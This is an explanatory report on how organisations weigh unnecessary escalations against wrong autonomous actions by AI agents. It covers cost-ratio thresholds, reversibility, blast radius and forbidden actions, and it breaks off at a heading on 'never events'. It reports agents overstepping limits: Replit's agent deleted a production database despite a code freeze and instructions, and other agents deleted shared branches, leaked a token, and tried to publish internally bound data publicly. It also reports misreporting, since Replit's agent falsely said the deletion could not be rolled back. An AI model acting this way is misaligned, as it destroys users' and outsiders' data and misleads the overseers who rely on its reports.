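# Acceptable failure for AI agents: unnecessary escalations and wrong autonomous actions

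## The two ways an agent can get a decision wrong

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, sending messages or moving money. An agent that works without a person approving each step can err in two ways. It can hand a case to a person who had no need to see it, or it can act when it should have stopped. The question of acceptable failure is how much of each error an organisation should tolerate, and which actions it should forbid no matter how good the agent's average record is. An agent of a given ability that asks more often will take fewer wrong actions but save people less work.

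Definitions of an agent vary. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says there is no consensus but lists common features, mainly that agents plan and act with some independence over several steps towards a user's goal. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines agents by their use of tools, which is useful because researchers can count tool calls. An action is then one use of a tool. An escalation happens when the agent stops and passes a decision to a person by asking for approval, asking a question or handing over the whole case.

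Decisions not to escalate are easier to overlook than escalations. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) points out that whenever an agent makes a tool call or commits a change, it has also chosen not to ask for guidance. An agent that runs for an hour without asking a question has made that choice at every step, and a test that scores only the finished task will miss most of those choices.

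### Four outcomes, and two agents that pay invoices

An agent can act or escalate, and either choice can be right or wrong for the case, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose an agent pays supplier invoices. Of 1,000 invoices, 900 are fit to pay and 100 need a person, perhaps because the supplier's bank details have changed. Agent A is cautious and agent B is bold.

| Outcome (invented figures) | The invoice | Agent A | Agent B |
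|---|---|---|---|
| Right action | Fit to pay; the agent pays it | 750 | 880 |
| Wrong autonomous action | Needs a person; the agent pays it | 10 | 40 |
| Needed escalation | Needs a person; the agent passes it on | 90 | 60 |
| Unnecessary escalation | Fit to pay; the agent passes it on | 150 | 20 |

Agent A decides 840 invoices correctly, or 84%, and Agent B decides 940 correctly, or 94%. Suppose each escalation costs $5 of somebody's time and each wrong payment costs $500. A's 240 escalations cost $1,200 and its 10 wrong payments cost $5,000, for a total of $6,200. B's escalations cost only $400, but its wrong payments cost $20,000, so its total is $20,400, more than three times A's, even though B is more accurate.

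Which agent costs less depends on the cost ratio, R, which is the cost of a wrong autonomous action divided by the cost of one escalation. Here R is 100. Measured in escalations, A costs 240 + 10R and B costs 80 + 40R, so they cost the same when R is 160/30, or about 5.3. Above that ratio, A is cheaper because the 30 wrong payments it avoids would cost more than its 160 extra escalations. With wrong payments at $500, B would be cheaper only if an escalation cost more than about $94.

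Ratios below 5.3 do occur. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), Bachar, Levi and colleagues studied content moderation, where a language model judges whether a post breaks a platform's rules and a person reviews the doubtful cases. They priced a review by the reviewer's hourly rate, and a missed error by the revenue lost when dissatisfied customers leave. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so R was about 1.6. If invoices had that ratio, B would cost a little over half as much as A.

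Sending all 1,000 invoices to a person would cost $5,000, less than using either agent. Ten of the 760 invoices that A pays are wrong, so each payment carries an expected loss of about $6.58, while asking a person costs $5. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju object to an agent that always escalates because it never reduces the human workload. That is true, but at these prices having a person check every invoice is worth the money. A is the cheapest of the three options only while R is between 5.3 and 76. Above 76, A should escalate more than it does, and a threshold derived from R sets how sure it must be before it acts.

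These simplified sums assume that the person always decides correctly and that a needed escalation costs the same $5 as an unnecessary one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model also applies one flat charge to every escalation. Bachar and colleagues reasonably credit the escalation of an error with the loss it averted, but their formula as printed also charges in full for each error that is not escalated, so an error counts twice in the comparison.

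Unnecessary escalations are also hard to measure. An escalation is unnecessary if the agent would have handled the case correctly, but once the agent stops, nobody sees what it would have done. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju avoid this problem by making the model commit to an answer before it chooses whether to act on it. Ordinary usage records don't include such an answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stops most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of its stops, by Claude's own classification). Anthropic cautions that some of the agent's questions may be unnecessary but cannot say how many.

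An action can also be unacceptable because the agent wasn't authorised to take it, even if the outcome is correct. IMDA lists unauthorised actions separately from erroneous ones, and gives the example of an agent that skips an approval that company policy requires. If the invoice agent pays a genuine bill above its spending limit, it has taken a wrong autonomous action, although the supplier received the right amount.

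### Why the two errors cost different amounts

A single figure of $500 covers mistakes whose costs vary widely. If the agent pays a regular supplier twice, the company can deduct the excess from the next bill, but if the agent pays a fraudster, the money is probably gone. Much of the difference comes from reversibility, meaning how fully somebody can undo an action and at what cost.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes. The first is calls with no outside effect. The second is restorable actions, and the third is compensable actions, where a known further step reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost. The fourth is actions that are hard to recover from because recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort. The fifth is irreversible actions, which are disclosures and unrecoverable destruction. An action counts as restorable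 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent's principal already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change in the meantime. An audit log can meet the first of these conditions without meeting the other two.

A refund often makes up for a wrong payment, but Waghmare and Sufi point out that a compensable action can still hurt people before the compensation arrives. For example, a company that gets its money back after three weeks may already have missed payroll in the second. IMDA classes payments as irreversible actions that should have a human checkpoint.

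Undoing an agent's action can itself do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all four test files, this erased the second writer's work along with the agent's. A procedure that merged the versions kept the second writer's work, but when both edits fell on the same line, it left the file unchanged for someone else to resolve. The files were small and synthetic, so the experiment shows that this loss can happen but doesn't measure how common it is.

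People also disagree about which class an action belongs to. Dayos, an automation company whose practice IMDA describes, scored its internal IT tickets on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent resolves 60% of tickets alone, proposes fixes for another 30% that an engineer must approve, and leaves 10% untouched. Dayos fully automates password resets and access requests because it regards them as fully reversible, whereas Waghmare and Sufi class changes to access and credentials as hard to recover from. Their classification seems the better default, since revoking a wrongly granted permission does not undo what someone read while they had it. Dayos does keep "permission modifications" in its highest-risk tier, so the disagreement may be partly about labels.

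Irreversible actions appear to be rare. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls, and Claude rated only 0.8% of them as irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Almost half of the sample came from software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to undo, so the figure is a poor guide to how often an agent that only makes payments would act irreversibly.

Actions also differ in blast radius, which is the number of people, records or systems they can affect. Paying one invoice to the wrong account misdirects a single payment, but saving the wrong account in the supplier's master record misdirects every later payment until someone notices. Agents misjudge blast radius. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code repository. The agent issued a delete for branches on the shared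 server that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

An action that is easy to undo can still have widespread effects. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a paper on a security-response agent, gives the example of quarantining a network's only active DNS server, the machine that turns names into addresses. Lifting the quarantine is simple, but until someone does, much of the network is unusable.

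*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) combines the two properties in one score for an agent that repairs failing servers:

rollback confidence = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

B is the estimated blast radius of an action, B_max is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions in the same incident, and r runs from 0 (cannot be undone) to 1 (easily undone). The agent acts alone if the score is at least 0.6 and otherwise sends the action to a person. Rolling back a configuration has an r of 0.90, so it passes even when it has the largest blast radius of the candidates. A restart has an r of 0.10. It scores 0.10 and goes to a person if it has the largest blast radius, but scores 0.775 and runs automatically if its blast radius is a quarter of the largest. The same restart can therefore pass or fail depending on the other candidate actions, because the score uses relative blast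 radius. An absolute limit on blast radius would be easier to defend.

A cruder way of sorting actions may be good enough. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a developer labels each type of action the web agent can take as never, always or possibly irreversible. Scrolling is never irreversible, so it runs at once. Uploading a file always is, so it needs the user's approval. Clicking a button might be, so a language model judges each click. Some kinds of wrong action are bad enough to block an agent's release however well the agent performs on average, and no value of R captures those.

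### When asking does harm

So far, each escalation has cost a flat $5. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) divides the cost into the interruption, the time the person takes to answer, and the delay while the task waits, weighted by urgency. In its running example, which is close to our invoice example, several agents each handle a purchase and share one procurement manager. Each agent's delay depends on what the others are doing, because a question that an agent could have answered from old orders may hold up one that only the manager can answer. In our invoice example, 150 of the 240 invoices in agent A's queue did not need to be there, compared with 20 of the 80 in agent B's.

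In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent waiting for an answer can continue with work that does not depend on it, and can withdraw its question if it finds the information first. This favours asking early when there is other work to do.

For some tasks, though, waiting for a person can itself cause harm. If an intruder has a live session on a company's network, an agent that stops to ask leaves the intruder connected, even when the case did call for a human decision. The design in *SENTINEL-RL* lets the agent sever a session or isolate an email on its own, because somebody can reverse those steps, but requires human authorisation before it wipes data or destroys a credential. IMDA recommends that systems deny an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. That is sound advice for paying a supplier's invoice, which can usually wait a few days, but it is much less obviously sound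 when inaction harms someone. In those cases, any assessment of an escalation has to include the harm done during the wait.

### What to call the errors

The literature has no settled names for these errors, and the most common pair of terms, "false positive" and "false negative", changes meaning from one source to another. A false positive is a result that reports something absent, so its meaning depends on what the test checks for. The classifier in Anthropic's Claude Code auto mode checks for dangerous actions, so a false positive is a safe action flagged as dangerous. In Bachar and colleagues' system, which checks for correct answers, a false positive is the opposite error, a wrong answer judged correct.

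| Source | Stopping something acceptable | Letting a mistake through |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (auto mode) | False positive | False negative |
| Bachar and colleagues | False negative | False positive |

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses the plainer terms "false alarm" and "miss". *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses "under-classification" for blocking safe actions and "over-classification" for letting dangerous ones through, which many readers would guess the wrong way round. Someone who applies a 5% false-positive rate from one of these settings to another may mistake unnecessary escalations for wrong autonomous actions, or the reverse.

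From here on, this report calls an agent's two kinds of error "unnecessary escalations" and "wrong autonomous actions" and avoids the terms "positive" and "negative". An approval check is any rule, model or person that allows or blocks a proposed action before it runs. Its false block rate is the share of acceptable actions it stops, and its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. If we treat each agent as a check on payments, agent A has a false block rate of 17% (150 of 900) and a miss rate of 10%, while agent B's rates are 2% and 40%. The denominator matters because a vendor could truthfully say that A's wrong payments are 10% of the invoices that needed a person or only 1% of all invoices.

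A false block does not always cause an unnecessary escalation. When the auto-mode classifier blocks an action, Claude Code first looks for a safer way to do the job, and the user hears about it only after repeated blocks. Most false blocks therefore lead to a retry and take none of the user's time.

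## From the cost of each error to a threshold for acting

Suppose the invoice agent has read a bill and estimates a probability p that paying it is right. If the agent pays, the expected loss is (1 − p) × $500. If it asks, the company spends $5 whether or not the question was necessary. The agent should therefore escalate when

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of an escalation

Dividing both sides by the cost of an error gives 1 − p > 1/R, so the agent should escalate whenever p is below the action threshold, 1 − 1/R. The threshold is 75% when an error costs 4 times as much as an escalation, 98% when it costs 50 times as much, and 99% when it costs 100 times as much, as it does for the invoice agent. If that agent is 98% sure of a payment, the expected loss from paying is $10, twice the cost of asking. At 99.5%, the expected loss is $2.50, so asking costs more than it saves.

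The threshold applies to each case, not to the agent's average. Agent A is right about 98.7% of the invoices it pays (750 of 760), yet it costs more than having a person check everything. Suppose its confidence score splits those 760 invoices into 600 safe ones, with 2 wrong payments among them, and 160 doubtful ones, with 8 (these figures are also invented). Payments in the doubtful group are right 95% of the time, so each has an expected loss of $25 and should go to a person. Agent A would then escalate 400 invoices at a cost of $2,000 and lose $1,000 on the 2 remaining wrong payments. The total of $3,000 is less than half of A's original $6,200 and less than the $5,000 cost of checking everything.

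### Chow, Elkan and the reject option

Chow (1957) applied this reasoning to machines that read characters and can reject a character instead of naming it. He gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the design with the lowest overall risk. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, a more recent paper on classifiers that can abstain, credits a 1970 paper by Chow with the cost-based model of this choice. An agent uses the same reject option when it escalates a decision to a person.

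*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general rule. The decision-maker assigns a cost to every combination of decision and true state, weights the costs by the probability of each state, and chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost. The escalation rule follows if acting correctly costs nothing, acting wrongly incurs the full cost of the error, and escalating costs the same in either state.

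Elkan also warned against economically incoherent cost tables. Measuring some costs from one baseline and the rest from another can produce such a table, and this seems to be why Bachar and colleagues' formula for content moderation counts an error twice. When a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, the simple rule gives a threshold of 36%, while their printed formula gives 68%. In practice, Bachar and colleagues tried cutoffs from 0.35 to 0.70 on held-out cases and kept the one with the lowest cost, which was consistently near 0.5. Trying cutoffs on past cases can correct for a somewhat inaccurate confidence score, but not for a mistake in the costs, because the costs determine which cutoff looks best.

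### Two theorems about the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that 1 − 1/R is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated. A calibrated agent is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence, and likewise at every other level. The proof considers one case at a time. Escalating has the lower expected cost when confidence is below 1 − 1/R, acting does when it is above, and the two are equal at that value. Moving the threshold either way therefore sends some cases to the more expensive option. This assumes that some cases fall near the threshold. If the invoice agent's confidence were always below 95% or above 99.5%, every threshold between those two values would produce the same decisions and the same cost.

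Their other theorem covers an agent whose confidence is off by a constant μ. The agent reports p + μ and compares it with the correct threshold, which is equivalent to comparing p with 1 − 1/R − μ. The expected cost rises as μ moves further from zero in either direction.

But overconfidence can cost the invoice agent more than underconfidence. If the agent is overconfident by 4 percentage points, it pays bills that are only 95% likely to be right, accepting an expected loss of $25 to save $5. If it is underconfident by 4 points, its reported confidence never reaches 99%, so it escalates everything. That wastes at most $5 per invoice, however underconfident the agent is.

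In practice, bias is rarely constant. Rezvanjoo (2026), in *The Threshold Is a Price, Not a Percentage*, an article for practitioners, gives the example of an agent that reports 95% confidence but is right 70% of the time. The expected loss from its errors is six times the figure calculated from its stated confidence. She adds that agents are often worst calibrated on rare, high-stakes cases, and that a good overall average can hide this. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. In their own experiments, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found most of the models they tested overconfident, so the condition in their first theorem is hard to meet.

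### When the reviewer misses errors

So far the person who receives an escalation has always decided correctly. Suppose instead that the reviewer misses a share m of the errors. Escalating then costs the review plus (1 − p) × m × the cost of an error, because some errors get through anyway. Review prevents only the remaining share, 1 − m, of the expected loss, and the threshold falls to

1 − 1/((1 − m)R)

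| Cost ratio R | Reviewer catches every error | Reviewer misses 20% | Reviewer misses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 37.5% | 21.9% | Never escalate |
| 4 | 75% | 68.8% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 87.5% | 80% |
| 50 | 98% | 97.5% | 96% |
| 100 | 99% | 98.8% | 98% |

When R is 1.6 and the reviewer misses half the errors, a review costs more than it could save, even if the agent is certain to be wrong. The lowest-cost policy is therefore never to ask for a review.

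A lower threshold for acting can be a sign of worse review. If the invoice reviewer misses half of the bad invoices, the cost of checking all 1,000 rises from $5,000 to $30,000, and the cost of using agent A rises from $6,200 to $28,700. Agent A is now the cheaper option, but only because checking has become so much less effective. If the reviewer missed only a quarter of the errors, the cost of using A would fall by $11,250. The team would do better to improve the review than to adjust the threshold.

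Rezvanjoo instead gives the reviewer an error rate h across all escalated cases, which makes the threshold 1 − 1/R − h. With R at 100, a reviewer who misses 5% of the agent's errors lowers the threshold only from 99% to 98.9%, while one who decides 5% of all cases wrongly lowers it to 94%. Her version suits a reviewer who decides each case from scratch and can turn a right answer into a wrong one. It also assigns every such mistake the full cost of an error, which seems too high for invoices, since wrongly holding back a good bill usually means paying it late. For a reviewer who approves or rejects a payment the agent has proposed, m is more useful. A team needs to know which of the two rates it has measured.

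### Delay and limited reviewer time

Delay adds to the cost of an escalation. If holding an invoice for review forfeits a $20 early-payment discount, asking costs $25 instead of $5, so R drops to 20 and the threshold to 95%. If waiting does as much damage as a wrong action, R is 1, the threshold is zero and the agent should act however unsure it is. This is why a security agent might be allowed to cut off an intruder without asking. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises customers to set a time limit for reviewers' decisions and to arrange a substitute for when the main reviewer is unavailable. Both measures limit the cost of delay.

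Reviewers also have limited time. tianpan.co's *Abstain or Escalate* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes the capacity of the review queue as a hard constraint that most teams fail to model. Suppose staff can review only 320 of the 400 invoices that agent A ought to escalate. The agent pays the other 80, which come from the doubtful group, unchecked at an expected loss of $25 each. Another review would prevent that loss, so $25 is the figure to use as the cost of an escalation while the queue is full. This gives a threshold of 95%, the point at which review capacity runs out. The shortage is also a reason to hire more reviewers, because each extra review would cost $5 and prevent an expected loss of $25.

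A busy queue can make reviewers less careful as well as slower. Rezvanjoo suggests that a specialist who receives forty routine refunds an hour will stop reading them within a week, though her figure is illustrative. AWS gives a similar warning about sending every action to a person. If Rezvanjoo is right, m depends on how much the agent escalates, so a team can't set the threshold without estimating how well people will review at the volume it produces.

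### Costs that differ from one action to another

A single R is correct only if each type of error costs about the same in every case. Perello Nieto's lecture *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making* lists this among the assumptions of Elkan's framework, in which costs depend on the decision and the true state but not on the particular case. Invoices violate this assumption because the loss depends on the amount paid. If a wrong payment of $50 loses $50, R is 10 and the threshold is 90%. For a payment of $5,000, R is 1,000 and the threshold is 99.9%. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (Elkan, 2001) describes work with Bianca Zadrozny on this harder problem, where the system has to estimate costs and probabilities that both vary from case to case.

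As a compromise, Rezvanjoo proposes grouping decisions into classes with roughly equal error costs and deriving a threshold for each. In her invented example, an agent handles support tickets, and each escalation costs £4. A botched routine refund costs £15, so the threshold is about 73%. Treating an account takeover as a routine request costs £2,000, so the threshold is 99.8%, which in practice means always escalating.

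But the agent may not know which class a case belongs to. At these prices, a 0.2% chance that an apparent refund request comes from a hijacked account is enough to justify asking, because 0.002 × £2,000 is £4. Rezvanjoo advises weighting the error cost by what the ticket might be and, when in doubt, using the cost for the worst plausible class. The weighting is sound, but the advice about doubt could undo most of the benefit of having classes, because it is possible to imagine fraud behind most refund requests. A team needs to estimate how often serious cases look like routine ones.

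### How teams estimate the costs

The cost of an escalation, mainly the reviewer's time at an hourly rate, is usually the easier figure to find. Rezvanjoo's £4 pays for about three minutes of a specialist's time, and the invoice agent's $5 would pay for six minutes at $50 an hour. A tianpan.co post on the economics of agents (2026) adds infrastructure, retries and human review to the price of the model. Some of those costs don't affect the threshold. If the agent reads an invoice before deciding whether to ask, the company pays for that reading whether or not the agent then escalates, so the expense matters only to whether the agent is worth having.

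The cost of an error also includes refunds, staff time spent on repairs, liability and lost trust. The first two are in the company's records. Rezvanjoo recommends asking finance and support staff about them, since they deal with the consequences of mistakes and tend to know these figures better than engineers do. Liability and lost trust are much harder to price. Bachar and colleagues' measure, the revenue lost when customers leave, is a reasonable stand-in for lost trust, but it relies on a forecast of why people leave and ignores harm to anyone who isn't a customer.

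Teams should also subtract from the cost of an error whatever it would still cost if someone caught it. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, a medical paper, gives an example in which an undetected disease costs 95 units and a detected one costs 15, so detection saves 80. Similarly, if a bad invoice takes $40 of staff time to sort out after the reviewer spots it, escalation saves $460, not $500, and the threshold is 98.9%. The adjustment is small here, but it would be large for errors that are expensive to deal with even when caught early.

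Rare losses cause more trouble than any of these details. Suppose, again with invented figures, that nine in ten wrong payments are duplicates that cost $50 each to recover, and one in ten is a fraud that costs $4,550. The average is still $500, but a team that looks up its last 20 wrong payments has about a 12% chance of finding no fraud among them. If it finds none, it will put the cost at $50 and R at 10, and let the agent pay invoices it is only 90% sure of.

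### Uncertainty about the ratio

A team that is unsure of the cost of an error should use the average across the possibilities, not the most likely value. An unlikely but very large loss therefore raises the threshold well above what a typical error would suggest. Suppose the invoice team thinks the average cost of a wrong payment is equally likely to be $100 or $900. The mean is $500, so R is 100 and the threshold is 99%. Calculating a separate threshold for each cost (95% and 99.4%) and averaging them would give 97.2%, which is too low, and the agent would act in cases it should escalate.

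Moderate mistakes about R cost little. If the true ratio is 100 and the team uses 50, the agent will pay invoices it is between 98% and 99% sure of when it should have asked. The expected loss on each is at most $10, which is $5 more than asking would have cost. If the team uses 200 instead, the agent will ask needlessly about invoices it is between 99% and 99.5% sure of, wasting at most $2.50 on each.

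Setting R far too low can cost much more than setting it far too high. A team that uses 10 when the true ratio is 100 can lose up to $45 more than necessary on a single invoice, whereas a team that sets R far too high wastes at most the $5 price of a review. This is a good reason to round R up when in doubt, as long as reviewers have time for the extra cases and still read them properly.

### One confidence cutoff for every action

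Many teams skip the cost calculation and write a single cutoff into the agent's settings. Rezvanjoo says most configurations set the escalation threshold at something like 0.90. *When Should AI Escalate to a Human?*, a post by the customer-service AI vendor My AskAI, describes the "standard advice" as answering directly above 90% confidence, adding caveats or a clarifying question between 60% and 90%, and escalating below 60%.

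A cutoff of 0.90 is optimal only when R is 10. For Rezvanjoo's account takeovers, an agent that acts at 90% confidence risks an expected loss of £200 to save £4. For her routine refunds, the cutoff is too strict, and the company wastes money by escalating tickets between 73% and 90% confidence. At 80%, for instance, it pays £4 to avoid an expected loss of £3. Rezvanjoo describes the waste as £4 spent to avoid £1.50, which isn't quite right, because that figure applies to a ticket at 90% confidence, which passes the cutoff.

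Some vendors vary the cutoff with the stakes, though perhaps not by enough. Nyckel's *Tuning Confidence Thresholds*, guidance for users of its classification software, suggests starting values that run from 0.60 for surfacing social-media posts to at least 0.95 for medical triage, legal review and action on fraud. These cutoffs correspond to a wrong decision costing between 2.5 and 20 times as much as a review. A wrong decision in medical triage surely costs more than 20 reviews, and the gap in stakes between the most and least serious uses must be far greater than eightfold. Nyckel advises users to begin conservatively, but 0.95 is too low to be conservative for a fraud case.

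A single cutoff is easy to explain and audit, and it loses very little if all of an agent's actions have similar costs. Separate thresholds leave fewer past cases in each class for checking the agent's confidence, and a threshold of 99.8% is useful only if somebody can tell an agent that errs once in 500 cases from one that errs once in 100. But for an agent that can both issue small refunds and change account credentials, the advantages of a single cutoff don't come close to making up for the £196 lost on each misjudged takeover. Two or three broad classes would remove most of that loss and leave few thresholds to maintain.

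Tuning a cutoff on past data doesn't remove the need to weigh errors against escalations either. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard studies systems in which a cheap language model passes difficult queries to an expensive one, and observes that existing approaches largely treat the threshold as a setting to find by experiment. An experiment can measure how many errors and escalations each cutoff produces, but someone still has to decide how many escalations are worth accepting to avoid one error.

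### The objection that the costs are guesses

Nobody knows exactly what a customer's trust is worth, so a threshold of 98.9% based on a guess at that value can look more precise than it is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that their model treats both costs as known and fixed, though in practice they may be uncertain or depend on the context.

The usual reply is that a team can't avoid the guess, because any cutoff implies a ratio, R = 1/(1 − cutoff). A team that chooses 0.90 has accepted, for borderline cases, one wrong action for every ten reviews it saves, even if nobody discussed it. Stating the ratio lets people debate it. A finance manager may have no opinion on whether 0.90 is a good confidence level, but will probably have one on whether to accept a $500 loss to save ten reviews that cost $50 each.

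This reply holds only if the confidence score is a real probability. My AskAI points out that support agents often get their scores by asking a language model how confident it is, which produces a judgement rather than a measurement. If cases scored at 95% are right only 70% of the time, a cutoff of 0.95 appears to set R at 20 but treats those cases as if R were about 3.3. The team hasn't meaningfully chosen either ratio, and it can't know which one it is using until it compares the scores with results.

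The reply also doesn't settle whose costs should count. Freese (2026) argues in *The Threshold Problem* that the risk levels at which AI developers promise to add safeguards or stop conceal a political judgement about who benefits and who bears the harm. The point also applies to much smaller decisions. When the invoice agent escalates needlessly, the supplier waits longer for its money, and the company's $5 doesn't include that wait. When a support agent wrongly refuses a refund, £15 may cover the company's costs but not the customer's. The formula allows a company to add these losses but doesn't require it to, and a company that counts only its own losses will get a threshold that suits only itself. Rezvanjoo's rule for the hardest cases is that if a team can't estimate what a mistake would cost, the agent isn't ready to act alone on that class of decision. An organisation may also decide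 that, for some actions, no number of saved reviews would justify even one error, in which case it needs to prohibit those actions rather than set a threshold for them.

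## Actions an agent must never take on its own

The invoice agent can look up a supplier's bank details, but its company doesn't let it change them, however confident it is. The company also won't release a version of the agent that can change them, no matter how many invoices that version pays correctly. A never-ship failure is a kind of wrong action that blocks release regardless of the agent's average performance. The usual safeguard is a ban that stops the agent from taking the action in daily use.

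### Two deleted databases and an incident log

In July 2025, an AI agent from the coding company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was testing the agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the deletion, and he later recovered the data by hand. The Stack noted that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and announced automatic separation of development and live databases.

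In a similar accident in April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies. The OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), describes a 30-hour outage that also disrupted PocketOS's customers. The last available backup was three months old, according to heise's *AI agent deletes data*. Tom's Hardware reported that the hosting company, Railway, later restored the data, apparently in full.

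Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents like these. Its published examples include an agent that deleted remote branches, as described earlier, one that uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the agent took initiative in a way the user didn't intend. A confidence threshold is weak protection against this, because an agent can be rightly confident that a step will finish the job and still have no permission to take it.

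### Tests for a forbidden action

The most obvious reason to forbid an action is that it can't be undone, but that depends on the surrounding system as well as the action. Both deleted databases turned out to be recoverable, although their owners were first told otherwise. After the PocketOS accident, Railway applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more broadly. Replit now keeps a removed production database for seven days before destroying it. A company can therefore make a ban less necessary by building a way to undo the action, though this won't reverse all the harm, since PocketOS's customers still had the outage.

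A routine action can become a forbidden one when its blast radius is large. In August 2026, Anthropic described an agent that tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. The agent had also queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Claude Code's auto mode stopped the commands. Ending one process is ordinary work, so a sensible ban would limit how many processes the agent can end, and whose. As explained earlier, a change to a supplier's bank details also has a large blast radius.

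Anthropic grades the severity of incidents by how irreversible the damage is and how far it spreads. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

Some of the people harmed may be outsiders. PocketOS chose to use a coding agent, but the car rental firms that relied on its software had no part in that choice. If the invoice agent sends a supplier's money to a fraudster, the supplier goes unpaid through no fault of its own.

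A user's consent can make an otherwise forbidden action acceptable. In Anthropic's configuration guide for auto mode, a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites shared history, but a request to force-push a particular branch does. Consent is also hard to judge automatically. In most of the missed dangerous actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. This is a good argument for banning some actions even with consent, because the classifier then wouldn't need to judge whether the user had agreed.

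An action can be off limits because it is illegal, even if nobody loses anything by it. If the invoice agent pays a genuine bill from a supplier under sanctions, the right company receives the right amount, but the payment may still be a crime. Anthropic's default block rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code or services without good reason, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. They have no separate category for illegal actions, which may be enough for a coding agent but not for one that moves money.

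Meeting one test isn't enough to justify banning an action. An email can't be undone once someone has read it, and IMDA classifies payments as irreversible too, but an invoice agent that couldn't pay anyone would be useless. A ban on changing bank details is easier to justify, because the action meets several of the tests and the agent can do nearly all its work without it.

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement described "hard denies", actions that the auto-mode classifier is designed never to approve. The only built-in one covers data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets somewhere external. Force-pushes and production deployments are "soft" denies, which a specific request can lift. This seems a reasonable place to draw the line, since a company may be able to restore a deleted file but can't take back a leaked secret. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, one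 of Anthropic's agents tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

### How a severity matrix works

Safety engineers often rank hazards by both severity and likelihood. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a widely copied standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, has four categories of severity. A catastrophic mishap could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, a critical one could cause permanent partial disability or cost at least $1 million, and a marginal one could cause lost working days or cost at least $100,000. Anything smaller is negligible. The standard assigns a risk level to each combination of severity and likelihood.

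| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

Under the standard, a hazard that could kill someone is a Serious risk if its probability is remote and a Medium risk if it is improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. Reducing the probability further does not change the rating unless the hazard can no longer occur. Training, warnings and protective equipment, however extensive, cannot bring a hazard to the "eliminated" level.

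The standard also ranks the ways of reducing a risk. Choosing a design without the hazard comes first, followed by altering the design, adding engineered safety features and installing warning devices. Signs, procedures and training come last, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. The code freeze in Lemkin's project was evidently only a procedure, because the agent could still delete the database. Replit's separation of the two databases is a design change.

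The matrix is awkward for an AI agent partly because it requires an estimate of likelihood. The Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a software function "difficult at best" to determine, so it uses the software's degree of control instead. Software that acts with no possibility of intervention needs the most thorough analysis and testing if a failure could be catastrophic or critical. This approach suits agents because their authority is much easier to establish than their chance of a rare failure.

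The other problem is the dollar amounts, which suit a defence ministry. Suppose the invoice agent wrongly changes the bank details of a supplier that sends one bill of $4,550 a week, and nobody notices for ten weeks (invented figures). The standard would class the $45,500 loss as negligible. A small company would need its own bands, which the standard allows if the right authority approves them.

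The matrix doesn't forbid anything either, since an official with enough authority can accept even a High risk. A team that wants a list of failures that always block release has to add its own rule, such as refusing to release any agent with a catastrophic hazard that the team hasn't eliminated.

### Medicine's "never events"

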